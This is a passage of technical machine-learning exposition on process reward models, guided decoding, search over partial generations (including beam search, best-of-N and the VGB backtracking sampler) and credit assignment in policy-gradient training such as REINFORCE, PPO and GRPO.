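| PARGS | 2.36 | 0.21 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| CARDS | – | – | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| FaRMA | – | – | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| Best of 10 complete answers | 2.20 | 1.15 | – | – |

ARGS, whose prefix scores could in theory be arbitrary, does better than Controlled Decoding in every column, so the reward models evidently generalise to prefixes to some extent. Training on prefixes seems to help further, since PARGS scores higher than ARGS in every column. The lead is clear in the first column, and it remains there when PARGS picks its tokens greedily, as ARGS does (2.06 against 1.57). In the 2025 columns the lead is only 0.10 and 0.22, and each average has a standard error of 0.16 to 0.19, so chance could explain it.

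FaRMA leads on summaries. On dialogue, CARDS has a higher average than FaRMA, but the difference is well within the margin of error, although the paper's text describes FaRMA as the best guided method there. FaRMA's speed advantage is more certain. It took 5 minutes on the dialogue test, while CARDS took 20 and the others took about half an hour.

The results are weak evidence about which of the four targets is best, because the methods also differ in their training data, their networks and how they choose tokens, and the same research group ran all the comparisons. On UltraFeedback, choosing the best of ten complete answers, which requires no prefix scores, beat every guided method by a wide margin.

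### Human step labels and sampled completions

In mathematics, a reasoning step is often a more natural unit than a token, because a person can check whether it is valid. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and co-authors at OpenAI, is the classic example. People marked each step of a language model's solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. A process reward model trained on about 800,000 of these labels picked correct solutions from a large pool more often than an outcome reward model did.

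Human annotators judge the reasoning step itself, so their labels don't depend on a continuation policy, but the labels are expensive. Math-Shepherd, by Peiyi Wang and co-authors, instead samples completions from each step and uses a program to check their answers against the known one. The step's label is either the share of completions that succeed, which estimates the value of the prefix, or a yes or no for whether at least one succeeds.

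Neither version measures whether the step is correct. Suppose a solution states that 7 × 8 = 54, and the model notices the slip and recovers in 30 per cent of its completions. In another solution, a correct and necessary lemma leaves such a hard remainder that the model succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. The wrong step then has six times the value of the right one. With eight completions and yes-or-no labels, the chance of a positive label is

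$$1-0.7^8\approx0.94\ \text{for the wrong step},\qquad 1-0.95^8\approx0.34\ \text{for the right one}$$

Sampling more completions corrects only one of these mistakes. With 64 completions, the lemma has a 96 per cent chance of getting a positive label, but the wrong step is almost certain to get one too.

Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. If the same model will finish the solution, a search procedure should use that model's chance of success, and an error the model reliably repairs does little damage. A person who wants to find where a proof goes wrong needs a different measure, because the chance of success can stay high after an error that the model can repair.

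*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* (2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, found that models trained on labels from sampled completions were worse at locating errors than models trained on labels from people or from a strong language model acting as judge. Scores in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) indicate the size of the difference. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, a version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained on human labels has an F1 score of 56.5, while a version trained on Math-Shepherd's labels has 28.9. The two datasets contain different solutions, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap.

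To fix this, the Qwen team kept only the examples on which sampled completions and the judge agreed. Its 72-billion-parameter model, which combines the two sources, scores 78.3. The team also warned against evaluating step scores only by how well they select complete solutions. A solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step, and a scorer that has in effect learned to predict the answer will then look better than one that marks the step as wrong.

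### Progress under a separate prover

The model that completes a solution can be different from the model being trained. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Amrith Setlur and colleagues score a step by how much it raises the chance of success when a separate policy, which they call a prover, completes the solution. This score is the step's advantage under the prover.

A prover that is too weak fails after almost every step, and one that is too strong succeeds after almost every step, so neither distinguishes good steps from bad ones. Suppose a step raises the base model's chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent, and the prover samples $K$ completions from the base model and keeps a correct one if there is any. If one completion has a success chance of $q$, the prover's chance is $1-(1-q)^K$.

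| Prover | Before the step | After the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (K = 1) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Best of 10 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Best of 100 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.006 |

The improvement appears five times as large with the best-of-10 prover and almost disappears with the best-of-100 prover. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a prover that complements the base model rather than the strongest one available. They report that search with scores from such provers was over 8 per cent more accurate than search with outcome reward models.

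Jia and colleagues prove that advantages under any prover leave the final ranking unchanged, but the choice of prover changes how credit is divided among the steps. A step score can therefore be interpreted only with reference to the prover that produced it. A large score doesn't show that the step was valid, since a prover can recover from errors.

### Scores with an estimate of their own reliability

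Sampled labels are also noisy. If a prefix has a true success rate of 0.5, the share of successes among 16 completions has a standard deviation of 0.125. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* that ordinary process reward models treat this share as exact and return a single number with no measure of its reliability.

Their model, BetaPRM, predicts a probability distribution for the success rate. The distribution is a Beta distribution with mean $\mu$, which serves as the usual step score, and concentration $\kappa$, which is large when the model is confident. Training maximises the probability of the observed number of successes $K$ among $N$ completions:

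$$P(K\mid N)=\binom{N}{K}\frac{B\big(K+\mu\kappa,\;N-K+(1-\mu)\kappa\big)}{B\big(\mu\kappa,\;(1-\mu)\kappa\big)}$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. A confident prediction in the wrong place makes the observed count very improbable, so it is costly. An extra penalty discourages high concentration where the mean disagrees with the observed share. The standard deviation of the predicted rate is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)}$. For a score of 0.7, it is 0.23 when $\kappa=3$ and 0.05 when $\kappa=99$, so two steps with the same score can deserve quite different treatment.

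Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on four sets of mathematical problems, most of them with images. A vision-language model, InternVL2.5-8B, wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and BetaPRM selected the one with the highest average step score after a deduction for uncertain steps. This raised average accuracy by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points over a standard process reward model trained on the same counts, depending on the scoring network. BetaPRM changes both the training loss and the selection rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. They also used BetaPRM's estimates to stop sampling early when one solution was reliably ahead, which saved up to a third of the tokens.

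BetaPRM's reliability estimate is about the success rate, so it can't detect when a step's success rate is a poor guide to its validity. If the model always recovers from a certain kind of error, BetaPRM should learn to give that error a high score with high confidence.

### Step checking that emerges from outcome labels

Fan and his co-authors do without step labels. In their method, TIPS (September 2026), a language model reads a complete solution, writes out its reasoning about it, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning rewards only that last prediction. The reward reinforces everything the model wrote, including the step marks, but the model gets no feedback on which marks were right. The method relies on the idea that careful checking leads to better predictions, so training should favour it.

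This differs from label inheritance because a wrong answer doesn't count as evidence against every step of the solution. The model can still mark nine steps as valid and one as invalid.

The results are remarkably good. All the rows below start from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Model and method | Labels | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct version, no further training | None | 63.8 |
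| Instruct, SCAN | Sampled completions with noise reduction | 61.7 |
| Instruct, ImplicitPRM | 197,000 outcome labels | 41.5 |
| Instruct, TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 77.7 |
| Thinking version, no further training | None | 60.3 |
| Thinking, TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |

ImplicitPRM derives its step scores from log-ratios, as DPO does, and its low result resembles those of DPO's token scores on the same test. Written reasoning appears essential to TIPS. Training raised the model's F1 score by 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it gave them without reasoning first.

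Fan and colleagues support the method with an inequality from information theory. Let $Z$ be the written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, $R$ the model's internal representation of the solution before it reasons, and $P_e$ the error rate of its final predictions. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the reasoning contains about the step labels. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, $H_b(P_e)$ is the binary entropy of the error rate, and $H(D\mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if all the step labels were known. Suppose the outcome is initially a coin toss (1 bit), the final prediction is wrong 10 per cent of the time (0.47 bits), and knowing the step labels would leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.33 bits of information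 about the step labels.

The inequality is too weak to explain the results on ProcessBench. The outcome is either right or wrong, so the bound cannot exceed one bit. Locating the first error in a ten-step solution, or determining that there is none, can take up to 3.5 bits. A model could therefore satisfy the inequality by detecting that something is wrong without locating the error. The bound also applies to the reasoning, not to the step marks that the model prints afterwards.

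Something like this shortcut occurs in practice. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its outcome predictions improved quickly, but its F1 score on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell. A version of the model that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures and kept those gains. Fan and colleagues recommend stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the model's responses become shorter, which requires no step labels.

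The gains are smaller for agents that use tools over many turns. On AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in such a task, TIPS raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter thinking model from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent. An agent may fail because it never looked something up, in which case there may be no single wrong step in the record.

Better error finding also improved the choice among finished solutions surprisingly little. After TIPS, the thinking model's F1 score on ProcessBench was 25 points higher, but when it selected one of eight solutions to each problem, its average accuracy over five sets of maths problems rose only from 72.8 to 73.3 per cent. A perfect selector would have reached 78.1 per cent.

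## Searching over partial generations

A guided generator follows one prefix to the end, while a search program extends several at once and discards most of them. Once the program discards a prefix, it can't reach any output that begins with it. Planning researchers have a rule for when discarding a prefix is safe, but the rule requires bounds on how good the prefix's completions can be, and for text a developer usually has only estimates.

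### When a partial plan can be discarded

The A* algorithm, which dates from 1968, finds the cheapest route through a network. For every partial route $s$, it adds the cost so far, $g(s)$, to an estimate of the remaining cost, $h(s)$:

$$f(s)=g(s)+h(s)$$

A* search always extends the route with the lowest $f$, which is the distance covered so far plus an estimate $h$ of the distance remaining. It stops when the route with the lowest $f$ is complete. That route is guaranteed to be the shortest if $h$ is optimistic, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining distance. Straight-line distance to the destination is optimistic in this sense. Suppose one complete route is 12 km long, and a partial route has covered 7 km and is still 6 km from the destination in a straight line. Every completion of the partial route is at least 13 km long, so the program can ignore it. If $h$ were the typical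 remaining distance by road, this reasoning would fail, because an unusually direct road might exist.

A similar rule works before any plan is complete. An abstract plan leaves its details open, such as "pick up the cup, then put it on the shelf". *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* gives the example of earning a PhD, which takes millions of actions at the level of reading a word or striking a key, too many to plan one by one. In *Angelic Hierarchical Planning*, Marthi, Russell and Wolfe (2008) put bounds on the cost of abstract plans. They call the approach "angelic" because the planner will later fill in the details to serve its goal.

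Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, state the rule for discarding such plans in terms of costs. In terms of rewards, let $\text{best}(p)$ be the highest reward among the completions of plan $p$. The best case $U(p)$ is a number that $\text{best}(p)$ can't exceed, and the guaranteed case $L(p)$ is a number that it certainly reaches. The program may discard plan $q$ if it keeps a plan $p$ with $U(q)\le L(p)$, because then

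$$\text{best}(q)\;\le\;U(q)\;\le\;L(p)\;\le\;\text{best}(p)$$

Vega-Brown and Roy also require that whenever the program replaces an abstract plan with more specific ones, every concrete plan that the abstract plan allowed must fit at least one of the new ones. No sequence of replacements and discards can then lose every optimal plan.

This rule is less demanding than dominance, which requires every completion of one prefix to beat every completion of the other. $p$ needs only one good completion because the planner will choose it, whereas a language model that finishes the text at random might not produce it.

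The bounds also have to be tight to save time. Wolfe, Marthi and Russell, in *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning*, timed several planners on a simulated robot that moves objects between tables. With three objects, a hierarchical planner without cost bounds took 657 seconds, one with optimistic bounds took 51, and one that also reused solutions to subproblems took 8. In a continuous version of the task, where the available bounds were loose, the planner without bounds took 18 seconds and the simple planner with bounds took 235.

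For open-ended text, the bounds are usually even weaker. Nearly any opening can still lead to an excellent answer, so the rule discards almost nothing. Search programs for text therefore rank prefixes by estimated scores, often averages, which means losing the guarantee.

Suppose that a program has three plans for an article and room to keep two.

| Plan | Scores of the articles it can lead to | Average | Best case | Guaranteed case |
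|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 one time in ten, otherwise 2 | 2.8 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 or 6, equally often | 6.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 or 3, equally often | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Ranking by average keeps plans 2 and 3 and discards plan 1, which leads to the best article. The rule with bounds keeps plan 1 and discards plan 3, because plan 3 can score at most 5 and plan 2 scores at least 6. If the only known upper bound on plan 3's score were 8, the program would have to keep all three.

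### Finding the best output and sampling good ones

Discarding plan 1 is a mistake only if the aim is to find the best output. A developer may instead want to sample from the distribution that maximises the penalised objective, which preserves variety and limits the damage when the reward is wrong. The two aims require different scores for the same prefix.

In the earlier maths example, with $\beta=5$ and a reference model that starts with prefixes A and B half the time each, the optimal distribution starts with A 43 per cent of the time, even though the best output, which scores 10, starts with A.

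| Score | A | B | Prefix with the higher score | Share of A when sampling with this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best completion | 10 | 6 | A | 69% |
| Value | 2 | 5.5 | B | 33% |
| Soft value | 4.1 | 5.5 | B | 43% |

Searching with the best-completion score finds the best output, but sampling with it produces A far too often. Sampling with the soft value gives the right proportions, but a search that uses it to keep only the higher-scoring prefix misses the best output, which scores 10. The ordinary value fails at both search and sampling.

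With exact best-completion scores, a search can find the best output by following the highest score at each token. Those scores are hard to obtain, but sampling completions gives an estimate of the average score. Rohatgi and colleagues show how badly beam search can do when it ranks prefixes by averages, even exact ones. In a 20-digit version of their example, the reference model writes random binary digits. Answers that begin with 1 always score about 0.002, while answers that begin with 0 score 1 if their last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise.

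The average score is about 0.002 for answers that begin with 1 and 0.001 for those that begin with 0. If beam search keeps at most 512 prefixes, then by the tenth digit it has dropped every answer that begins with 0, and its final answer scores 0.002. Sampling answers in proportion to their reference probability times their reward averages at least 1/3, even though beam search is the method designed to maximise reward. Beam search also does worse in a similar example that uses exact soft values with $\beta$ at about 0.08, where it scores 0.5 and sampling averages about 0.67. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search does better in other cases, so neither method is better in general.

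### How small errors grow

The proof that exact soft values make token-by-token sampling exact is short. Write $u(s)=e^{V_\beta(s)/\beta}$ for the exponential of the soft value. The generator draws each token with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_{t-1})\,u(s_t)/u(s_{t-1})$. When we multiply these probabilities over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_{t-1})\frac{u(s_t)}{u(s_{t-1})}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)\,\frac{e^{r(c,y)/\beta}}{u(c)}$$

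Searching over partial generations can be much faster than sampling whole answers and rejecting the bad ones. Suppose that the reference model picks each letter uniformly at random from a, b and c, and only texts without a c are valid. In this yes-or-no case, $u(s)$ is the chance that a random continuation keeps the text valid. Sampling whole 20-letter texts produces a valid one about once in 3,300 attempts, whereas checking each letter as it arrives and replacing any c takes an average of 1.5 attempts per letter.

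The cancellation depends on exact values. In the example of Rohatgi and colleagues, suppose the estimated value is right except when the latest letter is an a, where it is 20 per cent too high. The generator still never produces a c, but the probability of an a is now $1.2/2.2$, or 54.5 per cent, instead of 50 per cent. This raises the expected number of a's in a 400-letter text from 200 to about 218. A correct sampler would exceed 218 only about 3 per cent of the time, so a small error at each letter makes the typical long text unusual. In general, the distance between the two distributions grows with the size of the error times the square root of the length, until they barely overlap.

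Errors in a score's timing can be worse than errors in its size. In another of their examples, the model writes random binary digits, the reward is the share of 1s, and $\beta$ is one divided by the length. The optimal distribution makes each digit a 1 about 73 per cent of the time. If each prefix's score is the true value of the prefix one digit shorter, the score is always within a factor of two of the truth, but it is the same for both possible next digits, so the generator still writes 1s half the time. A process reward model could have this fault if a wrong step in a proof becomes recognisable only in the next line.

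Errors don't grow in this way if the scores are internally consistent. The estimate $\hat u$ is consistent if every prefix's value equals the average of the values one token later, weighted by the reference model:

$$\hat u(s)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)\,\hat u(s,y)$$

Consistent values are the exact values for some reward, though perhaps the wrong one. The cancellation still works, so the sampler produces exactly the optimal distribution for that reward. If $\hat u$ is never wrong by more than 20 per cent, the probability of any finished text is wrong by a factor of at most $1.2^2=1.44$, regardless of length.

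The scores in the letter example break this condition because they add a new 20 per cent for every a without carrying the earlier increases forward. A consistent score that led to the same distribution would have to make a text with 218 a's about 27 times as valuable as one with 200, which is a large error.

Ordinary regression on sampled completions does not enforce consistency. Log-ratio scores like DPO's are consistent automatically, because next-token probabilities add up to 1. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier researchers found such implicit scores more effective for token-by-token guidance. But consistency controls only how errors accumulate, so if the implied reward scores finished answers wrongly, the sampler will reproduce the mistake.

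### Random backtracking

The algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, lets the generator take tokens back. It treats the prefixes as a tree. Each prefix has one parent, which is one token shorter, and one child for every possible next token. The program walks around this tree at random. At each turn, it stays where it is with probability one half, and otherwise it moves to a neighbour with a probability proportional to

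$$\text{parent: }\hat u(s),\qquad\text{child: }\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)\,\hat u(s,y)$$

The design generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum used in 1989 to turn rough counts of a problem's solutions into nearly unbiased samples of those solutions.

Multiplying both weights by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$ shows why the walk corrects errors. The connection between a prefix and its parent then has the same weight, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\hat u(s)$, from either end. In the long run, a walk with this symmetry visits each place in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A finished output has only one connection. If the program uses the true outcome reward for finished outputs, that connection has weight $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)\,e^{r(c,y)/\beta}$, so the walk visits finished outputs in the right proportions. The scores of unfinished prefixes affect how long the walk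 takes but not how often it visits one finished output relative to another.

In the letter example, the walk still enters prefixes ending in "a" too often, but it compensates by stepping back from them more often. When it moves from the middle of a text, it steps back about 52 per cent of the time if the latest letter is "a" and 48 per cent if it is "b".

The main theorem assumes that the program knows the true outcome rewards and that every other score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth. For outputs of $H$ tokens, the number of moves needed to come within a distance $\delta$ of the optimal distribution is of the order of

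$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta)$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The permitted error per token doesn't have to shrink as the text gets longer, which is the improvement over ordinary guided sampling. The price is the square of the length. With exact scores the walk steps forward and back about equally often, so it wanders. For 400 tokens, $H^2$ is 160,000, while ordinary generation takes 400 steps. The walk may also stop on an unfinished prefix, and having to repeat it raises the total to the order of $H^3$. A variant that lingers on finished outputs brings this back to $H^2$.

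A uniform limit on errors is a lot to ask of a trained network. A second theorem allows large errors on rare prefixes and doesn't need the true outcome reward, but it promises much less. With probability at least $1-\delta$, an output drawn from the optimal distribution has a probability under VGB of at least

$$\frac{\delta}{48H(1+\varepsilon)^2}$$

times its optimal probability. For 100 tokens, $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\delta=0.1$, that is about one part in 69,000. The guarantee means that VGB doesn't effectively lose the good outputs, so drawing many samples and keeping the best can recover them. The number of moves in this theorem grows with the fifth power of the length.

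Ordinary training doesn't ensure even this weaker assumption. The assumption limits the average error on prefixes that the optimal model would write, but the training data usually come from the reference model. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small average error under the reference model isn't enough, and neither is a small mean-squared error in the soft values. The reference model may rarely generate the prefixes that matter most, so a scorer can be uninformative on those prefixes and still have a small average error.

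The experiments use small problems. With trained scores on the letter task, VGB came closer to the correct distribution than token-by-token sampling, and the gap grew with output length. On a task where some positions give the scorer almost no information until later, VGB found valid outputs faster. In a harder test, a small language model completed strings of nested brackets from an unusual beginning. The researchers compared VGB with methods that choose or reject whole blocks of tokens, using various block sizes and a similar number of model calls. None of these settings beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

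The gains on realistic text are more modest. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths more closely than token-by-token sampling did, with an error of about 70 (standard error 8) against 92 (standard error 7). The two methods were about equal on the types of objects in the test cases and the share of distinct outputs. When the model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent.

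VGB generally needed more computation than plain sampling. The experiments also stopped each walk at its first finished output instead of running it for the required number of moves, which can bias the results. The experiments therefore support the idea of backtracking more than they test the theorems.

### When guided beam search should help

Most search over reasoning steps uses beam search with a process reward model. The main alternative is best-of-N, which generates $N$ complete solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. If a solution has 20 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and guided search has a 2 per cent chance of choosing a wrong step each time, then the search succeeds in $0.98^{20}$, or about 67 per cent, of cases.

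If the unguided model gets each step of a 20-step solution right 80 per cent of the time, eight complete solutions include a correct one only 9 per cent of the time, so guided search is far better. At 97 per cent per step, eight solutions almost always include a correct one. Best-of-N then needs one good judgement at the end, while guided search needs 20 in a row. To match best-of-N, guidance would have to make fewer errors than in the first case, which may be difficult when the remaining wrong steps are the most convincing ones.

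*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the length advantage precise for a version of beam search that scores prefixes by the model's own probabilities and uses a reward model only at the end. If the correct token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 positions, a complete sample is right about once in 38,000 attempts. The compute beam search needs depends mainly on the difficulty of single tokens, so it grows much more slowly with length.

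When a search estimates probabilities from samples, rare tokens occasionally turn up often enough by chance to look promising and displace the correct prefix. He et al. construct a case in which plain beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time unless it draws more than $C^2/16$ samples per prefix, where $1/C$ is the probability of the correct token. For $C=50$, that is about 156 samples. If the search ignores tokens below a minimum estimated frequency, the required number grows roughly in proportion to $C$ instead of $C^2$.

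The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that every prefix of the best answer is clearly more probable than every other prefix of the same length. Under this assumption, choosing the most probable token at each step would find the answer if the probabilities were known exactly. In an example from He and colleagues where the assumption fails, a search that keeps one prefix loses the best answer at least three times in four, however many samples it draws. The theorem is therefore of little use for problems where the model gives a wrong approach a higher probability than the right one.

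### When more search makes things worse

In 2024, Charlie Snell and co-authors found that beam search guided by a process reward model beat best-of-N on maths problems at small budgets, but not at large ones. Beam search helped most on fairly hard problems. On easy ones, more search lowered accuracy, apparently because it found steps that scored well but were wrong. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, attribute such declines to distribution shift, since a search uses its scorer on prefixes unlike those the scorer was trained on.

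Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, offer a formula for the point at which wider search stops helping. They consider one correct candidate whose true quality is higher by $\Delta$ than that of the $n-1$ wrong ones, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every score. The highest score among the wrong candidates then overstates their quality by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$, which exceeds the quality gap once the number of candidates passes

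$$\hat n=1+e^{\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

$\hat n$ is between 2 and 3 if the gap equals the noise, and about 91 if the gap is three times the noise. So a slightly better scorer can make a much wider search worthwhile.

The formula describes when a wrong candidate is likely to score highest, but search can still help in those cases. With 16 candidates and a gap equal to the noise, the correct one scores highest about 26 per cent of the time, while a random pick finds it 6 per cent of the time. In this model, choosing the highest score always beats choosing at random. For search to reduce accuracy, there must be another problem, such as a scorer that systematically favours certain wrong steps.

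Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. With $k$ beams, the program generated $k^2$ candidates at each step and kept $k$.

| Model | Change in accuracy from 1 to 4 beams, scored by perplexity | Accuracy with 1 beam | Accuracy with 4 beams, scored by a process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −3.9 points | 42.3% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.4 points | 59.2% | 65.4% |
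| Qwen2.5 7B | about 0 | 71.7% | 75.1% |

(Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds its own text, and the search preferred low values.)

The losses under perplexity suggest a systematic preference for fluent but wrong reasoning, not just noise. The gains with the process reward model are substantial, but one beam is a single unselected solution, which takes much less compute than a search with four beams. The experiment does not include best-of-N with the same compute.

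*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also holds the search procedure fixed and changes the scorer. Each search kept four prefixes and tried up to 12 continuations of each. With 12 continuations and scorers built on a 4-billion-parameter model, the paper's scorer beat one trained only on outcomes by 4.9 per cent on both maths tests. A scorer trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse than either. As in the perplexity experiment, the result depends heavily on the scorer, so a general conclusion about beam search would be hard to defend.

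### Comparisons at equal budgets

Recent comparisons mostly show that guided search has little or no advantage over best-of-N. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search did not beat best-of-N even though it generated considerably more text. The process reward model became less reliable as the reasoning got longer, and the methods that need accurate scores at every prefix did worst. The tree-search method with the best average rank uses only the scores of finished solutions.

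*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) gives each method the same number of candidates. The results below are for the small model Phi-3.5-mini with 64 candidates on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Beam search without a process reward model | 53.0% |
| Best-of-N | 65.8% |
| Beam search guided by a process reward model | 66.4% |
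| The same search with a penalty against over-optimisation | 70.2% |

Plain guided search scored only 0.6 points higher than best-of-N. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on easier school problems, it scored 87.5 per cent, while a variant of best-of-N scored 88.8. The penalised search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings and took almost no extra time. It uses the same process reward model as plain guided search, so much of the plain version's weakness seems to come from relying too heavily on high scores.

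Guided search uses slightly more compute than independent sampling for the same number of candidates, because it calls the scorer more often. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) counts these calls for text models that fill in blanks over 128 denoising passes. Eight guided candidates, each scored twice, need $8\times128+8\times2=1{,}040$ passes. Eight independent outputs, each scored once at the end, need 1,032. Guidance therefore gets less than 1 per cent more compute, but it still underperforms, as the paper's title indicates.

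Outside mathematics, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) had a language model score the potential of partial answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100. The judge saw marking criteria that the model writing the answers did not. Beam search improved as its budget grew and beat a single direct answer in most comparisons, but with Llama 3.1 8B on science questions it did worse than the direct answer, especially at small budgets. Choosing among complete answers gave consistently better results as the number of answers rose.

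One exception is AdaSearch, which beat best-of-N with the same compute. But its dialogue answers were short, with at most four blocks, so it made few decisions. In a long proof, a search has to make many early decisions, and their effects may not show up in the scores until much later.

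## How credit lands on the wrong steps

Delayed effects are a problem for training as well as search. A proof may fail because of one line, but the reward arrives only after the last line. Many algorithms then apply that reward to every token, so some of the credit is undeserved. Averaging over many samples removes this error if it is noise, but not if it is bias.

### Why the final reward is right on average

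Training tries to raise the expected reward $J=\sum_y\pi(y\mid c)\,r(c,y)$. Since the gradient of $\pi$ equals $\pi$ times the gradient of $\log\pi$, and the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens,

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(c,y)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_{t-1})\Big]$$

This is the policy gradient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the REINFORCE algorithm follows it directly by sampling an answer and multiplying every token's update by the final reward.

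This gives each token the right credit on average. Take a particular prefix and next token, and average the final reward over everything the model might write afterwards. The result is the token's Q-value. We can also subtract the prefix's value without changing the average update, because the probabilities of the next tokens always add up to 1:

$$\sum_{y_t}\pi(y_t\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s)=\nabla\sum_{y_t}\pi(y_t\mid s)=0$$

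Multiplying each token's update by the final reward therefore has the same average effect as multiplying it by the token's true advantage. Unlike label inheritance, the policy gradient doesn't depend on every step of a good answer being good. But it does require samples from the current model, because Q-values are averages over that model's continuations.

The algorithm can subtract any baseline that depends only on the prefix, for the same reason. Such a baseline doesn't introduce bias, though a bad one can add noise instead of reducing it.

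### One decisive error in four steps

Suppose a solution has four steps, and the model independently makes a mistake in each with probability 0.2. A mistake in step 3 makes the answer wrong, while mistakes in the other steps are harmless. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the expected reward is 0.8. With this as the baseline, training multiplies the update for every step of a correct answer by +0.2, and for every step of a wrong answer by −0.8.

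| Step | Average if the step is sound | Average if the step is flawed | A failed solution, flawed only in step 3 | A successful solution, flawed only in step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

The failed solution makes three sound steps less likely along with the real error, and the successful one makes a mistake more likely. These undeserved multipliers cancel only over many samples, leaving credit on step 3 alone. Among 100 solutions, about 20 have a flawed first step, and their average multiplier is typically still about 0.09 away from zero. If solutions had 400 steps instead of four and still only one mattered, each update would contain 399 undeserved changes instead of three.

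If the developer trains repeatedly on the single failed solution, nothing offsets the penalty on its sound first step, so each pass makes that step less likely. A fixed dataset with one or two answers per prompt has this problem to some degree, although similar prompts can correct part of it.

Old samples create a bias. If an earlier model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ wrote the answers, the exact gradient needs a correction for the whole answer:

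$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid c)}\,r(c,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid c)\right]$$

This ratio varies widely. If the new model makes each of 500 tokens 1 per cent more likely, the ratio is about 145. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, therefore corrects each token separately, by a factor of 1.01 in this example, and stops rewarding changes that push a token's ratio too far from 1. This is much more stable, but it ignores changes in how the model reaches a prefix and how it continues afterwards. In the earlier maths example, training on old samples would still penalise the clever substitution after the model had learned to carry it out.

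### What GRPO changes

GRPO, which some of the diffusion methods borrowed, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It avoids training a separate value network, which is usually about as large as the model itself. If a group of $G$ answers to one question has rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, every token of answer $i$ receives the same advantage:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

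The original loss also averages over the tokens of each answer, which divides each token's update by the answer's length. *VGGRPO* (An, Kupyn and colleagues, 2026) applies GRPO to video, again with one advantage for all denoising steps.

Equal credit is consistent with the exact gradient, since REINFORCE does the same. Subtracting the group's mean also does little harm. *REINFORCE++* (2025) shows that because each answer contributes to its own baseline, the expected signal shrinks to $1-1/G$ of its proper size, or seven eighths with eight answers. The two divisions have larger effects.

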